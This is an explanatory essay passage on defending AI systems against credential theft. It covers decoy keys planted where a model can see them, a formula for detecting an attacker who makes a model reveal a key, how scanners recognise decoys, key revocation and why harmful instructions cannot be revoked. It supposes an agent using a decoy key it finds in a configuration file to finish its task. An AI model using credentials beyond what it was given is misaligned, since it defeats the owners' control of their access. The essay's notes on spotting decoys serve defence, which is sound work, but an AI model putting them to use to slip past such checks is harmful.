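A decoy credential is a working key that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes AWS keys of this kind. A company only has to leave one in a text file where a thief might look. Unlike an output filter, a decoy can reveal a theft that went unnoticed, because the thief sets off the alarm by trying the key.

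Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how an attacker stole secrets from the software company and ran TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. TruffleHog's validity check, which also helps defenders identify live keys, tested a decoy key and so alerted the company.

Suppose a model can see m real keys and k decoys, and an attacker gets it to reveal one at random. If a detector misses a revealed decoy with probability β, the chance of detection is:

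P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, three decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance is 3/4 × 0.99, or about 74%. If a credential-holding service keeps the real keys, m is 0 and the chance rises to 99%, since every key the model can see is a decoy. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell the keys apart. An attacker who knows which key is real can ask for that one.

Some decoys are easy to recognise. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) announced that the scanner could identify decoys from one free public service without using them, though not decoys from the paid or self-hosted versions. *PHANTOM* (2026) notes that decoys made from a template can look false because they lack the organisation-specific names and details found in real credentials.

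*PHANTOM* also treats any use of a decoy as an unambiguous violation, which is too strong for a company that uses agents. An honest agent might find the decoy in a configuration file and use it while trying to finish its task. The alarm would still be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove there was an attacker.

### Cancelling a leaked key

Revoking a key means having its issuer stop accepting it. Deleting the file that contained the key isn't enough, because Chen and Zhang found that secrets in agent skills survived in forks, which are other developers' copies of a project.

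Before disabling a leaked key, the owner has to create a new one and put it in every program that used the old one. Any program the owner misses will stop working when the old key is disabled. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that companies leave leaked keys active because they fear such outages. A credential-holding service makes the change easier because the key is in one place.

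GitGuardian retested a group of keys that had been confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so about one in 12 of the remaining keys stopped working during that year. By contrast, 23% of the keys leaked in 2025 no longer worked. Owners seem to either cancel a leaked key fairly soon or leave it for years.

The 64% is a share of the keys that GitGuardian could test and that still worked when it first checked, not of all leaked secrets, so it excludes keys that owners had already cancelled. A valid key may also be harmless, and GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Kenney and colleagues cite academic research by Meli and colleagues, which also found that many keys in public code stayed valid long after publication. This supports the general finding, though not the exact percentage.

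### Why nobody can revoke instructions

A key works only as long as its issuer accepts it, so revoking it makes every copy useless at once, including copies the owner doesn't know about. The online shop could do the same by replacing MAPLE15 with a new staff code. Neither step would reverse earlier use, so customers would keep the discounts they had received, and a thief would keep any data taken with a stolen key.

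Harmful instructions have no issuer who can revoke them. Once a user has a working runbook for an attack, the developer can close the account and improve the classifiers, but these steps only prevent further answers. The closest substitute for revocation is to fix the weakness that the instructions exploit. This can work for a software flaw if everyone who uses the program installs the fix, but not for instructions for making a chemical weapon.

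A company that discovers a leaked key an hour late may still prevent most of the harm. But refusal and the classifiers have to stop dangerous instructions before the user has read enough to act on them. This is a good reason to tolerate more false alarms for the most dangerous instructions than for keys that a company can quickly replace.
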